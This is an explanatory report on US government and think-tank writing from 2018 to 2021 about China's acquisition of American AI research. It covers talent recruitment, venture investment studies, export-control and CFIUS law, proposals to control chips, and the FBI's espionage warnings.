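# US national security writing on the theft of AI research before 2022

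## What AI research consisted of and how it could leave the country

Between 2018 and 2021, US officials, commissions and think tanks repeatedly warned that China was acquiring American research in artificial intelligence (AI) through investment in start-ups, recruitment of scientists, ties between universities, and espionage. These are all routes for technology transfer, the legal or illegal movement of know-how, designs or products from one country or organisation to another. Legal transfer was harder for officials to address because the United States had few tools for stopping it and good reasons to allow most of it.

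The concern was partly military. During the Cold War, government-sponsored research produced much of the technology behind American weapons. By 2018 the Pentagon expected the next generation of that technology to come largely from young companies with civilian customers. Brown and Singh (2018), in *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, warned that a rival able to invest in those companies would gain experience with new technology as early as the United States. One of their examples was image recognition, which online shops and social networks use but which can also help track terrorists.

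### The parts of an AI project

Most AI research around 2018 was machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A team building a speech recogniser, for instance, would design a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it) and gather many hours of recorded speech with transcripts. It would then run a training program on specialised chips until the network made few enough mistakes. A foreign company or government that wanted the same ability could try to obtain the design, the data, the training program, the chips or the finished network.

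| Asset | What it was | Usual status around 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Researchers and engineers who knew how to make training work | Free to change jobs on an international market |
| Ideas | Network designs, training methods, experimental results | Public, in papers and conference talks |
| Code | General programming tools, and programs for particular experiments or products | Tools and much research code public; product code secret |
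| Training data | Images, text, recordings and other examples | Academic collections public; companies' records of their users mostly secret |
| Trained models | AI systems after training on data | Many research models public; commercial models secret, with their use sold as a service |
| Chips | Graphics processors and similar hardware | Sold openly; designs and manufacturing methods secret |

Leading laboratories published most of their methods and much of their code. Google released TensorFlow, its toolkit for building neural networks, as open source in 2015, and Facebook released a rival, PyTorch, in 2017. In June 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the network design used in later language models, in a paper that anyone could download. In the autumn of 2018 Google released the code and trained model for BERT, then one of the best language models. Companies had commercial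 reasons to be this open. The academics they wanted to hire expected to keep publishing, and outsiders who learned a company's tools also improved them.

Chinese researchers made full use of this openness, and contributed to it. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributed China's strong position partly to its access to foreign technology and research partners. Even purely Chinese successes often built on open-source software from international groups. The report also cited a Tsinghua University study in which more than half of China's AI papers had co-authors in other countries. The National Academies' *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022) named AI as an example of a technology "platform", which countries share so widely that they can hardly protect it without harming everything built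 on it.

Published papers, however, seldom recorded the settings that had failed or the tricks needed to keep a long training run on hundreds of chips from going wrong. People who had that knowledge took it with them when they moved, which is one reason so much of the early warnings is about recruitment. CNAS reported that Chinese leaders saw their country as weak in top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors.

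Chinese companies depended on foreign chips in a different way. They could buy chips, but buying them did not give the companies the ability to make their own. CNAS gave the example of DJI, the Chinese company that led the world market in consumer drones. American parts, mostly semiconductors, made up nearly 35 percent of the cost of materials in its products.

Model weights later came to dominate the debate, but they had a small place in it before 2022. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they hold nearly everything the training produced. The larger version of BERT has about 340 million of them. At four bytes each, they take up roughly 1.4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without paying to train it. In 2018 there was little reason to steal such a file because laboratories gave so many away,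 although that custom was already weakening. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and it did not release it until that November.

### The two Chinese policies that US documents cite most

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the goal was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The drafters wrote that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few leading researchers. Much of what they proposed was domestic, including new AI degrees, more doctoral places and large state research projects. US authors repeatedly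 quote two passages, on foreign recruitment and overseas investment. The first orders special channels for recruiting top foreign scientists and teams, use of the existing Thousand Talents scheme, and "flexible introduction", meaning that an expert could contribute through joint projects or technical advice. The second promises help to Chinese AI companies that buy or invest in foreign firms or set up research centres overseas. Neither passage calls for breaking the law, and elsewhere the drafters asked for stronger protection of intellectual property. But they also wanted AI to pass freely between civilian and military users, so an American defence official could read an ordinary company purchase as a possible gain for the Chinese armed forces.

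The Thousand Talents Program was one of China's many talent recruitment programmes, state schemes that pay scientists abroad to move to China or work for it part-time. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body, began its Hundred Talents Program in 1994. The Thousand Talents Program dates from 2008 and has since been absorbed, according to a list of such schemes by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The Communist Party's Organization Department ran it, and its first aim was to bring back about 2,000 overseas Chinese within five to ten years (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2009). Salvino (2015), in *China's Talent Recruitment Programs*, put enrolment at 4,000. Long-term recruits had to spend at least six months a year in China, and short-term recruits two months a year for three years. Pay matched Western salaries and came with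 housing and large research grants. Many recruits kept their jobs abroad. One of those Salvino interviewed had agreed to spend three months a year in the city of Qingdao but spent only a few weeks there. Chinese institutions often tolerated this because a well-known name helped them win government money. Salvino called the results mixed, and CSET later used data to try to find out whether AI researchers in particular had gone back. The part-time contracts were the difficult ones for American universities, because a professor could have a second employer and laboratory without the university knowing.

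### What US law covered

AI research could leave the country legally, for example when a Chinese student took a doctorate at Stanford, a company in Shenzhen bought a software licence, or a Beijing fund took a small stake in a robotics start-up. In *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, Hannas and Chang (2019) judged that the main practices behind AI transfers to China were not illegal, though they put many organisations in a separate "extralegal" class because outsiders could not see enough of their dealings to tell whether they were legal. Four bodies of rules determined which transfers were illegal or needed the government's permission.

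The first is criminal law, under which economic espionage has been a federal crime since October 1996. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021) section covers anyone who steals, copies without permission or knowingly receives a trade secret, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or its agents. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Ordinary theft of trade secrets is a separate offence that does not require a foreign government to be the intended beneficiary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). An engineer who takes files to a private Chinese competitor may therefore be guilty of only the ordinary offence. Both crimes require a trade secret. Under the U.S. Code (2021), information qualifies only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret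 and it has economic value because others do not generally know it. Unreleased code, private data and the weights of a commercial model can therefore qualify, but a method in a published paper cannot.

Export controls are rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system for most civilian technology with military uses. Under the Bureau's *Deemed exports* guidance, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident. A laboratory may therefore need a licence before a visiting engineer joins a project. The controls cover only what is on the lists, and they broadly exempt research that scientists ordinarily publish.

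The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for risks to national security and can set conditions on a deal or advise the President to block it. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its other members include the Secretaries of Defense, State and Commerce and the Attorney General. Companies usually decide whether to notify the committee, but it can also open a review on its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), Congress wrote the review process into law in 1988, when Japanese firms were buying American defence suppliers, and strengthened it in 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy operations at six US ports. Until 2018 the committee could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of an American business. A law passed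 that year let it also review some minority stakes, including stakes in companies that work on critical technologies.

The last of the four is a rule that restrains the government. In 1982 the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic science, paid for a study of how American technology was reaching the Soviet Union. The panel found that a good deal had reached it, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. President Reagan's administration built on that finding with a directive, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (September 1985), known as NSDD-189. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design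 and production. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control of federally funded work, the agency must classify it, and officials may not create a category between classified and open. The agency should decide whether to classify the work before it awards the grant.

NSDD-189 makes an exception for restrictions provided in US statutes, which leaves room for export-control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive also covers only federally funded research, and by 2018 companies were paying for a large share of the leading work in AI. This mattered less than it might have, because the companies published too. Once a method was published, it was no longer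 a trade secret, and export controls did not stop anyone from using it. Nor did any of these rules stop a researcher from taking a job in Beijing. In early 2018, US law protected secret files, listed technology and the ownership of companies, but did not restrict most movement of people and ideas.

### The main documents, 2018–2021

The documents differ in authority. Some are official warnings, and others are studies whose authors spoke only for themselves or their institution.

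- January 2018: Brown and Singh, a study for the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies. Its purpose was to measure Chinese investment in American start-ups. MacroPolo (2018), a think tank's site on China's economy, reported that it circulated inside the government from early 2017 and became public in March 2018.
- September 2019: Hannas and Chang, a think-tank survey for CSET of the channels through which China gained access to foreign AI. A private foundation, Open Philanthropy, provided most of CSET's early money.
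- December 2019: *Fundamental Research Security*, by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government. The National Science Foundation commissioned it to assess foreign influence on open research.
- December 2019: *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, by Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues at CSET, a think-tank study of whether foreign AI graduates stay in the country.
- July 2020: a speech by FBI Director Christopher Wray at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. This was an official warning to the public about Chinese espionage and influence.
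- March 2021: the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018 and which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. It gave advice to Congress and the President, who were free to ignore it.
- October 2021: *Protecting Critical and Emerging U.S. Technologies from Foreign Threats*, by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the office that leads US counterintelligence. This was an official warning to companies and universities in AI and four other fields.

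## The Pentagon's 2018 investment study and the debate over export controls on AI

Before 2018 no US agency tracked foreign investment in American start-ups unless a foreign buyer was acquiring the company. In their DIUx study, Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh tried to fill that gap for China. Brown had been chief executive of the security company Symantec, and Singh had worked on economic relations with China at the National Security Council. They reported that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 percent of American venture deals from 2015 to 2017 and warned that such deals gave China early access to new technology. Later in 2018 Congress widened the government's powers over both foreign investment and exports. Officials then had to decide which parts of AI they could usefully control.

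### How Brown and Singh counted deals

A start-up normally raises money in rounds (seed, then Series A, Series B and so on), and in each round several investors buy small stakes together. Brown and Singh took their figures from CB Insights, which sells data on private investment, and counted every round with at least one investor from mainland China or Hong Kong. They found 537 such investors, including individuals, venture funds, state-backed funds and the internet companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

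Between January 2010 and October 2017, Chinese investors joined 1,201 funding rounds for young American technology companies. Those rounds raised about $31 billion, or 8 percent of the $372 billion invested in such companies over the period. The share peaked at 16 percent in 2015, when they joined 271 rounds worth $11.5 billion. It was about 10 percent in 2016 and 2017.

These percentages describe the value of the rounds, although the study's summary calls them a share of deals. They also include every participant's money, so if a Chinese fund put $1 million into a $50 million round, the full $50 million went into the total. Brown and Singh estimated that Chinese investors themselves contributed $3 billion to $4 billion in 2015, or 4 to 6 percent of the $72 billion that start-ups raised that year. In an appendix, however, they put Chinese investment for 2015 to 2017 at $24 billion, which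 is the full value of the rounds. A single large round could also move the result. The augmented-reality company Magic Leap raised almost $800 million in February 2016 from a group that included Alibaba, and that round made up about 13 percent of the year's figure for China.

AI was a small part of the total. Chinese investors joined 81 rounds in AI companies between 2010 and 2017, and those rounds raised about $1.3 billion. Nearly all of this came after the start of 2014. Financial technology ($3.5 billion) and augmented and virtual reality ($2.1 billion) were larger. The AI figure is probably too low, because the study lists some companies that depended on AI, such as the self-driving car developer Zoox, under other headings.

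### Whether a deal shows that knowledge moved

A third of the Chinese-backed funding rounds were seed rounds and another quarter were Series A. Brown and Singh inferred that the investors wanted an early look at promising technology. They expected AI to become a component of many later products, as semiconductors had, so a country that lost its lead in AI would also fall behind in those products. They wrote that many of China's government-funded venture firms wanted to gain experience with advanced technology and recruit talent as well as make money. One of their examples was Westlake Ventures, a Silicon Valley fund owned by the Hangzhou city government. They also wrote that the military might be unable to work with a start-up once it had taken Chinese money, even if no technology leaked.

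A stake in a company transfers know-how to China only if the investor sees non-public technical information and passes it to people who can use it. Investment data do not show whether either happened. A small shareholder commonly receives financial reports and has no right to see source code. An investor with a board seat, or one that is also a customer, may learn much more. The data also exclude investors who hear a start-up's plans in detail and then decide not to invest.

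The study has few cases that would show whether Chinese investment led to the theft of technology. The fullest concerns Quixey, a Silicon Valley company that built technology for searching inside apps. Alibaba was a large investor and an important customer. According to Brown and Singh, Alibaba refused to pay for custom work and then used Quixey's shortage of cash to obtain favourable financing terms. This is evidence of hard bargaining, but the account does not mention any code or design leaving the company. Brown and Singh conceded that there were too few examples to show a "standard playbook" in which China combined investment with hacking and other methods. Another case was HAX, a Shenzhen programme that put $25,000 to $100,000 into each hardware start-up, including one that made a robotic mouse for cats. The study's estimate of $300 billion a year in stolen intellectual property came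 from an earlier report and did not measure investment.

Three years later, Kagan, Gelles and Arnold (2021) of CSET examined AI companies more closely in *From China to San Francisco*, using a different database, Crunchbase. They compared 177 leading American AI start-ups, taken from lists by Forbes and CB Insights, with leading start-ups in other industries and with AI start-ups of all kinds.

| Group of US start-ups | Companies | Share of rounds with a Chinese investor | Share of money raised in those rounds |
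|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI start-ups | 177 | 8% | 15% |
| Leading start-ups in other industries | 151 | 6% | 15% |
| All AI start-ups | 3,029 | 5% | 12% |

Chinese investors' presence in the leading AI companies is 15 percent rather than 8 percent when measured by value, because they tended to join large rounds. By value, they were no more prominent in leading AI companies than in other leading start-ups. However, 20 percent of the leading AI start-ups had at least one Chinese investor, compared with 13 percent of the others, a statistically significant difference that suggests some preference for AI.

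Kagan and colleagues could not tell whether the investors wanted profit, technology or both. The three companies with the most Chinese investors were the self-driving vehicle developers Pony.ai and TuSimple and the chip company Kneron. All three operated in both China and the United States, so know-how could move between the two countries within each company, regardless of who owned its shares.

Brown and Singh had good evidence that Chinese investors were in a position to learn about American AI. That evidence is a reasonable basis for examining particular deals, especially those that give investors a board seat or access to technical staff, but it is not enough to estimate how much China learned.

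### The gap in the rules and the two laws of 2018

Brown and Singh's description of the law was better supported. CFIUS could review only deals that might bring foreign control, so it could not review minority stakes or many joint ventures, technology licences and purchases of assets from bankrupt companies. The committee was handling about 150 cases a year and had no budget of its own.

Export controls were poorly suited to protecting early technology because the control lists mostly described products, and a start-up might spend years on a technology before it had anything to sell. Young companies often lacked the staff to follow the rules, and enforcement officials did not seek out start-ups or examine their relations with investors. Brown and Singh thought the government already had enough legal authority to control early technology, but the Departments of Defense, State and Commerce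 had not agreed on what to protect. They also pointed out that officials did not screen student visas by field of study. They assumed that nearly all Chinese graduates went home, an assumption CSET later tested for graduates in AI.

Congress acted on both investment and exports in the defence authorisation act that President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The investment part was the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which Senators John Cornyn and Dianne Feinstein had introduced in 2017. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, the government fellowship that placed Brown at DIUx, presents the study and the law together in *Exploring China's Technology Transfer Strategy*.

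FIRRMA let CFIUS review a minority investment in a company that works with critical technology if the investor gains at least one of these rights:

- access to technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings;
- a part in decisions about the technology, other than by voting shares.

A passive stake without any such right stayed outside the new power. Congress had in effect tied the review to whether an investor had a way to learn something, which the deal counts had not measured. FIRRMA also required notice to the committee for certain deals, as the law firm White & Case explained to its clients. Kagan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that CFIUS rarely used its power over minority stakes, citing the fact that it had blocked only five investments in 30 years. That count leaves out investors who withdrew or never came forward.

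The other law was the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Its section 1758 required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and to control their export. Officials had to consider how far other countries had developed a technology, whether controls would hold back American work on it, and whether controls would slow its spread abroad. They had to require a licence to export any listed technology to, at least, countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo such as the one on China.

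The two laws worked together because FIRRMA's critical technologies included whatever the Commerce Department listed under ECRA. The law firm Akin Gump explained in *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* (2018) that listing a technology could restrict its export, limit its release to foreign persons inside the United States and require investors to notify CFIUS of minority stakes of any size. A broad definition of emerging AI would therefore affect a company's sales, hiring and fundraising.

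### What counted as "emerging" AI

The Commerce Department's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), issued by its Bureau of Industry and Security on 19 November, asked the public to help define emerging technologies. It listed 14 broad areas of technology, which CM Trade Law's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control* (2018) described as largely consistent with those in the DIUx study. Its 11 examples under AI included neural networks, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation, game playing, deepfakes, cloud services and AI chips. At the time, a company needed a licence to export technology in these areas only if it was going to embargoed countries, state sponsors of terrorism, or certain restricted users or uses.

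The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice requested comments and imposed no controls. The Bureau said it was looking for specific technologies within the listed areas and did not intend to extend the rules to fundamental research. But the AI list covered nearly the whole field, and companies had little basis for predicting which parts the government would choose. *A Look at New Limits on Geospatial Imagery Software*, an article by lawyers in Law360, later observed that the Bureau had used broad categories without describing the threat that existing controls failed to address.

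Some of the responses questioned whether the technologies were emerging at all. The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a technology policy institute, pointed out that companies had used expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists, for almost 40 years, and that parts of language processing went back to the 1950s. It urged the Commerce Department to leave AI and machine learning out altogether. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2019), a digital-rights group, repeated the point about the technologies' age. In its *Comments to U.S. Department of Commerce*, the free-market R Street Institute warned against overly aggressive controls.

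University associations were less hostile. In a joint letter published by COGR, an association of research universities, they welcomed the exemption for fundamental research and took it to mean that academics could go on publishing. But universities and companies also employed foreign staff, and physics societies feared that employers would need export licences for them. In comments on quantum technology, reported in the American Institute of Physics' policy news, the societies said the pool of qualified people was small and very international. The same problem could arise in AI, where a control meant to keep knowledge from China could have made it harder to employ Chinese researchers in the United States.

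The first AI control under ECRA was far narrower than the list. On 6 January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) imposed a licence requirement on one kind of program for analysing satellite images and similar data. The software had to do all of the following:

1. let a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses on screen, to produce examples of what to look for and what to ignore;
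2. adjust the examples of the target to a common scale, colour and rotation;
3. train a deep neural network on the examples;
4. use the trained network to find the same objects in other images by matching their rotation.

Exporters needed a licence to send the software to any country except Canada. But the definition did not cover software that lacked any one of the four features, or general tools such as TensorFlow. It would not have covered a trained network on its own either, because it described a program for making such networks.

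The Bureau of Industry and Security placed the software in a temporary class that expires after a year unless the government extends it. US officials also proposed the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common export control lists. The pandemic kept the group from meeting formally in 2020 and left too little time for the proposal in 2021. The Bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) therefore extended the American rule for a third year, to January 2023. By then the United States had spent at least two years controlling a minor piece of software without its allies. Brown and Singh had warned that international agreement on a control could take up to three years and might never come.

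### Flynn's argument for controlling chip-making equipment

The month after the satellite-image rule appeared, CSET published Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a nine-page brief on what the government should do next. The brief opens in much the same words as CSET's *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), an earlier comment on the Commerce Department's request. Flynn examined software, algorithms, data, chips and chipmaking machines, and asked whether a control on each would work.

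Flynn began with general-purpose software, meaning free toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch and the published algorithms behind them. He compared a toolkit to a machine shop, which can make many specialised tools. Controls would not stop such software from spreading, because researchers everywhere already had copies and the companies that wrote it wanted as many users as possible. Google gave TensorFlow away, so unlike a company that sells expensive software, it had no reason to fight piracy.

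The controls would also harm the United States. Developers abroad would keep improving the toolkits together online while Americans worked under restrictions. Small companies would struggle most with the cost of compliance. More than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants, and foreign researchers might leave or stay away if they needed licences to work with their colleagues. Flynn also expected researchers to resist. Many had objected when OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, even though the company was acting voluntarily.

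Flynn considered software for particular applications, "trained algorithms" and data with military uses, a proper target for control. A company that had paid to build such a product would want to keep it from being copied, so its interests would match the government's. But he thought new rules were mostly unnecessary. The Commerce Department's list already covered software specially designed to develop, produce or use controlled goods, and its entries for crime-control equipment could extend to surveillance systems. The separate munitions list covered military technical data. He thought the government could meet any remaining need by extending existing controls on particular users and uses.

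The satellite-image rule counts against this part of Flynn's argument. The Bureau reserves the temporary class for items that deserve control but that no existing entry describes, so in January 2020 the government had just found a specialised AI product that its lists did not cover. Flynn partly addresses this by allowing for extensions of the current approach, but the lists were less complete than he suggested.

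Flynn's main recommendation was to control exports of the equipment used to make advanced chips. Training modern AI takes a great deal of computing power, and the best chips for it come from factories that depend on a few equipment suppliers. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold about 94 percent of the world's chip-making equipment. One Dutch company, ASML, made the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. It produced only a few dozen a year, at about $116 million each, and could not meet demand. These machines are harder to smuggle or steal than files, and copying them would take years of experience and billions of dollars. Flynn reasoned that if China could not buy the equipment, it would have to keep buying chips from companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, whose governments could then influence how China used them.

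Flynn thought the order of the controls mattered because, if the United States stopped selling chips while China could still buy the equipment to make them, Chinese customers would pay Chinese factories to produce substitutes. His example was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer that used Chinese processors and became the world's fastest in 2016. He wrote that its builders had turned to Chinese processors after US export controls kept out Intel's Xeon chips.

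The history fits the argument less well than he implied. The Xeon chips that Washington blocked in 2015 were meant to upgrade a different machine, Tianhe-2, and a Sunway supercomputer was already using Chinese processors in 2011. Export controls probably strengthened China's wish to make its own chips, but they did not start the project behind TaihuLight.

### GPT-3 and the premise of narrow models

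Flynn's treatment of software rested on the claim that general AI toolkits and algorithms could do nothing useful until someone trained them on specialised data, usually huge collections that people had labelled by hand. The resulting system could then serve only "a single, narrow purpose". On this view, the general tools were already public and the valuable trained models had known uses, so the government could decide whether to control a model by asking what it was for.

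This was a fair description of most commercial AI in early 2020. A network that recognised tumours in scans could not translate a letter. But there was already evidence against it, some in Flynn's own references. The paper he cited for GPT-2 is titled *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in web text, without labels for any task, yet it could answer some questions and produce crude summaries and translations. Its results on most of these tasks were poor, which may be why Flynn did not treat it as an exception.

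In May 2020, three months after the brief, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that made the exception hard to ignore. GPT-3 also learned by predicting text. A user could describe a new task in ordinary language, add a few examples and often get a usable answer without further training the model. With the same weights, it could translate, answer questions, write a news story or produce simple code. In June OpenAI began offering access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers.

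GPT-3 did not fit either of Flynn's categories because it was a trained model with no particular application. A rule for software "specially designed" for surveillance equipment or weapons would not normally cover a model designed for general use, even if a buyer could adapt it to those purposes. Existing lists therefore did not cover general trained models in the way Flynn had said they covered trained algorithms. He had also expected companies to give away general software and guard specialised products, but OpenAI was guarding GPT-3, a general model, because it hoped to sell access to it. This made such models more practical to control than TensorFlow, since the owner already had a reason to keep the weights from leaking.

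The rest of the brief holds up fairly well without this premise. Published algorithms were no easier to recall after GPT-3 than before. The case for controlling equipment became stronger, because training a large general model took far more computing power than most narrow systems needed, and a country without advanced chips would find it harder to build one. Flynn did not account for a foreign government stealing the finished weights, which would let it avoid using most of that computing power.

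### Chips and models after 2020

The United States later adopted much of Flynn's advice on equipment, though not in the order he proposed. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and, at the same time, of the machines for making them. Japan and the Netherlands added their own equipment controls in 2023. In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made on older foreign machines. Washington later relaxed part of its chip policy. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for such sales case by case.

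In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The rule exempted models whose developers had published the weights. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to withdraw it.

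## Warnings from the FBI and counterintelligence officials

The FBI investigates economic espionage and other foreign spying inside the United States. From 2018, its director, Christopher Wray, repeatedly warned that China was stealing American technology on a huge scale, but he said very little about AI research in his speeches. Officials named AI as a target more clearly in October 2021, when the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) included it among five sectors that most needed protection.

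### What Wray's case counts measure

Wray gave the fullest version of his warning at the Hudson Institute on 7 July 2020. It belonged to a series. The national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, had made similar points in June, and the Secretary of State and the Attorney General were due to speak on China within weeks, as Axios reported in *FBI director says China aims to become "world's only superpower"* (2020). The transcript by Mead and Wray (2020), *The Threat Posed by the Chinese Government and the Chinese Communist Party*, covers both the speech and the questions afterwards. Wray gave these figures:

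- nearly 5,000 active FBI counterintelligence cases, almost half of them related to China;
- a new China-related counterintelligence case about every 10 hours;
- more than 1,000 investigations into actual or attempted Chinese theft of American technology, and over 1,000 more China investigations of other kinds;
- a rise of about 1,300 percent in economic espionage cases with a link to China over the previous decade.

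Wray's figures are counts of investigations, which begin with a suspicion. Under Justice Department guidelines, FBI agents can open a preliminary investigation based on an allegation, but a full investigation requires specific facts that point to a crime or a threat to national security. Wray did not say how many investigations were of each kind, or how many the FBI had closed without finding anything.

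One new case every 10 hours comes to almost 900 a year, but the FBI made far fewer arrests. In February 2020 its head of counterintelligence, John Brown, said the bureau had arrested 24 people in China-related cases in 2019 and 19 more since the new year, according to The Independent (2020). The number of cases is not a count of thefts, but the low number of arrests does not show that most of the suspicions were wrong. Some suspects live in China, and the FBI may prefer to watch a suspected agent, warn the company or have a visa revoked.

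The 1,300 percent rise is also hard to interpret. It means 14 times as many cases, but Wray gave no starting figure. If there were about 1,000 cases in 2020, there would have been about 70 a decade earlier. The figure does not separate increased theft from increased investigation, and closer attention probably explains part of the rise. The Justice Department had made Chinese economic espionage a priority in November 2018 under its China Initiative, and the FBI had appointed staff in all 56 field offices to build contacts with local companies and universities.

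FBI Director Christopher Wray told a Senate committee in April 2021 that the FBI was still opening a China-related case every 10 hours. By January 2022 the pace had slowed to one every 12 hours, with more than 2,000 cases open, according to ClearanceJobs' *The Chinese Threat Is Real* (2022).

Court cases are better evidence, because prosecutors have to set out what the defendant took. Adam Hickey, a Justice Department official, told universities in October 2019 that about 80 percent of federal economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60 percent of trade secret cases had some connection to China. His slides do not give the number of cases or define a connection. The percentages suggest that China accounted for most of the foreign theft that prosecutors had found and were willing to take to court.

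### Wray's examples and the place of AI

Wray's main examples of theft from companies came from older industries. Hongjin Tan, a scientist at a petroleum company in Oklahoma, stole trade secrets that Wray valued at more than $1 billion. Shan Shi, in Texas, obtained secrets about syntactic foam, a light material that the navy uses in submarines. Hao Zhang took designs for parts of wireless devices from two American companies. Tan and Shi had both applied to the Thousand Talents Program.

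*From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a November 2025 review by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives more detail on two of these cases. A jury convicted Shi of conspiracy to steal trade secrets, not of economic espionage, and he received 16 months in prison. Zhang's theft was already old when Wray cited it. Zhang and a former fellow student, Wei Pang, had left their American employers in 2009 for Tianjin University, which helped them disguise where the technology came from. One of the companies found out only when Pang's former boss visited his laboratory in Tianjin and recognised the company's designs. The FBI arrested Zhang in 2015, and a court convicted him of economic espionage in 2020. A rise in cases can therefore reflect thefts from many years before.

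The university examples were mostly medical or scientific, and they concerned concealment. Prosecutors accused Qing Wang, formerly of the Cleveland Clinic, and Simon Ang of the University of Arkansas of hiding their participation in Chinese talent programmes while taking federal grants, though they later dropped the case against Wang. Xiao-Jiang Li, who had studied Huntington's disease at Emory University, admitted filing a false tax return. The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber faced charges of lying to federal authorities. When a viewer asked what share of the FBI's cases against researchers involved the transfer of significant research, Wray gave no breakdown. He said prosecutors used whatever charges they could most readily prove, and sometimes chose a charge to protect secret sources.

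Wray raised AI in the speech when discussing stolen personal data. He blamed China for the thefts of records on about 150 million people from the credit agency Equifax, 80 million from the health insurer Anthem and more than 21 million from the government's personnel office. He said one reason for the thefts was that China wanted to lead the world in AI, and such thefts "feed right into" its development of AI tools. The other reason he gave was that the records helped China's intelligence services choose people to recruit.

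Wray's claim is about training data, one ingredient of AI, and he gave no example of China using the records for training. A spy agency could use names, debts and employment histories to build a system that picks out officials with money problems. But the records would do little to improve image recognition or machine translation, and they would not help Chinese engineers learn how to design or train a better model.

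During the questions, Mead asked which areas Chinese espionage focused on. Wray said thefts tended to match the industries in China's published plans, and he named aviation, health care, robotics and sometimes agriculture. Robotics uses AI, but he did not mention AI research itself.

Wray's other speeches followed much the same pattern. In July 2018, in the Aspen Security Forum's *A Chat with the Director of the FBI*, he said that economic espionage investigations in all 50 states led back to China, and gave examples ranging from corn seeds in Iowa to wind turbines in Massachusetts. In April 2019, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Christopher Wray*, he listed AI with deepfakes, drones and cryptocurrencies as technologies that made the country more vulnerable. In *FBI Director Christopher Wray's Opening Remarks*, given at a conference on the China Initiative in February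 2020, he spoke of rice and corn seeds, wind turbine software and medical devices, but not AI. At a joint event with Wray in July 2022, it was the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who told companies working on AI that their know-how was probably of interest to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Politicsweb's *FBI and Mi5's warning of Chinese spying in and against the West*.

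Prosecutors had few AI cases to cite. ITIF describes an engineer who took files from Apple's self-driving car project in 2018 and pleaded guilty in 2022, and a Google employee who worked on AI and founded a company in China in 2023.

Wray's speeches are therefore good evidence that the FBI regarded China as the main threat to American technology in general, but weak evidence that it had found much theft of AI research. The FBI may have known of cases it could not discuss. But most AI methods were public at the time, so there was less need to steal them than to steal a secret manufacturing process.

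### The FBI's advice to universities and companies

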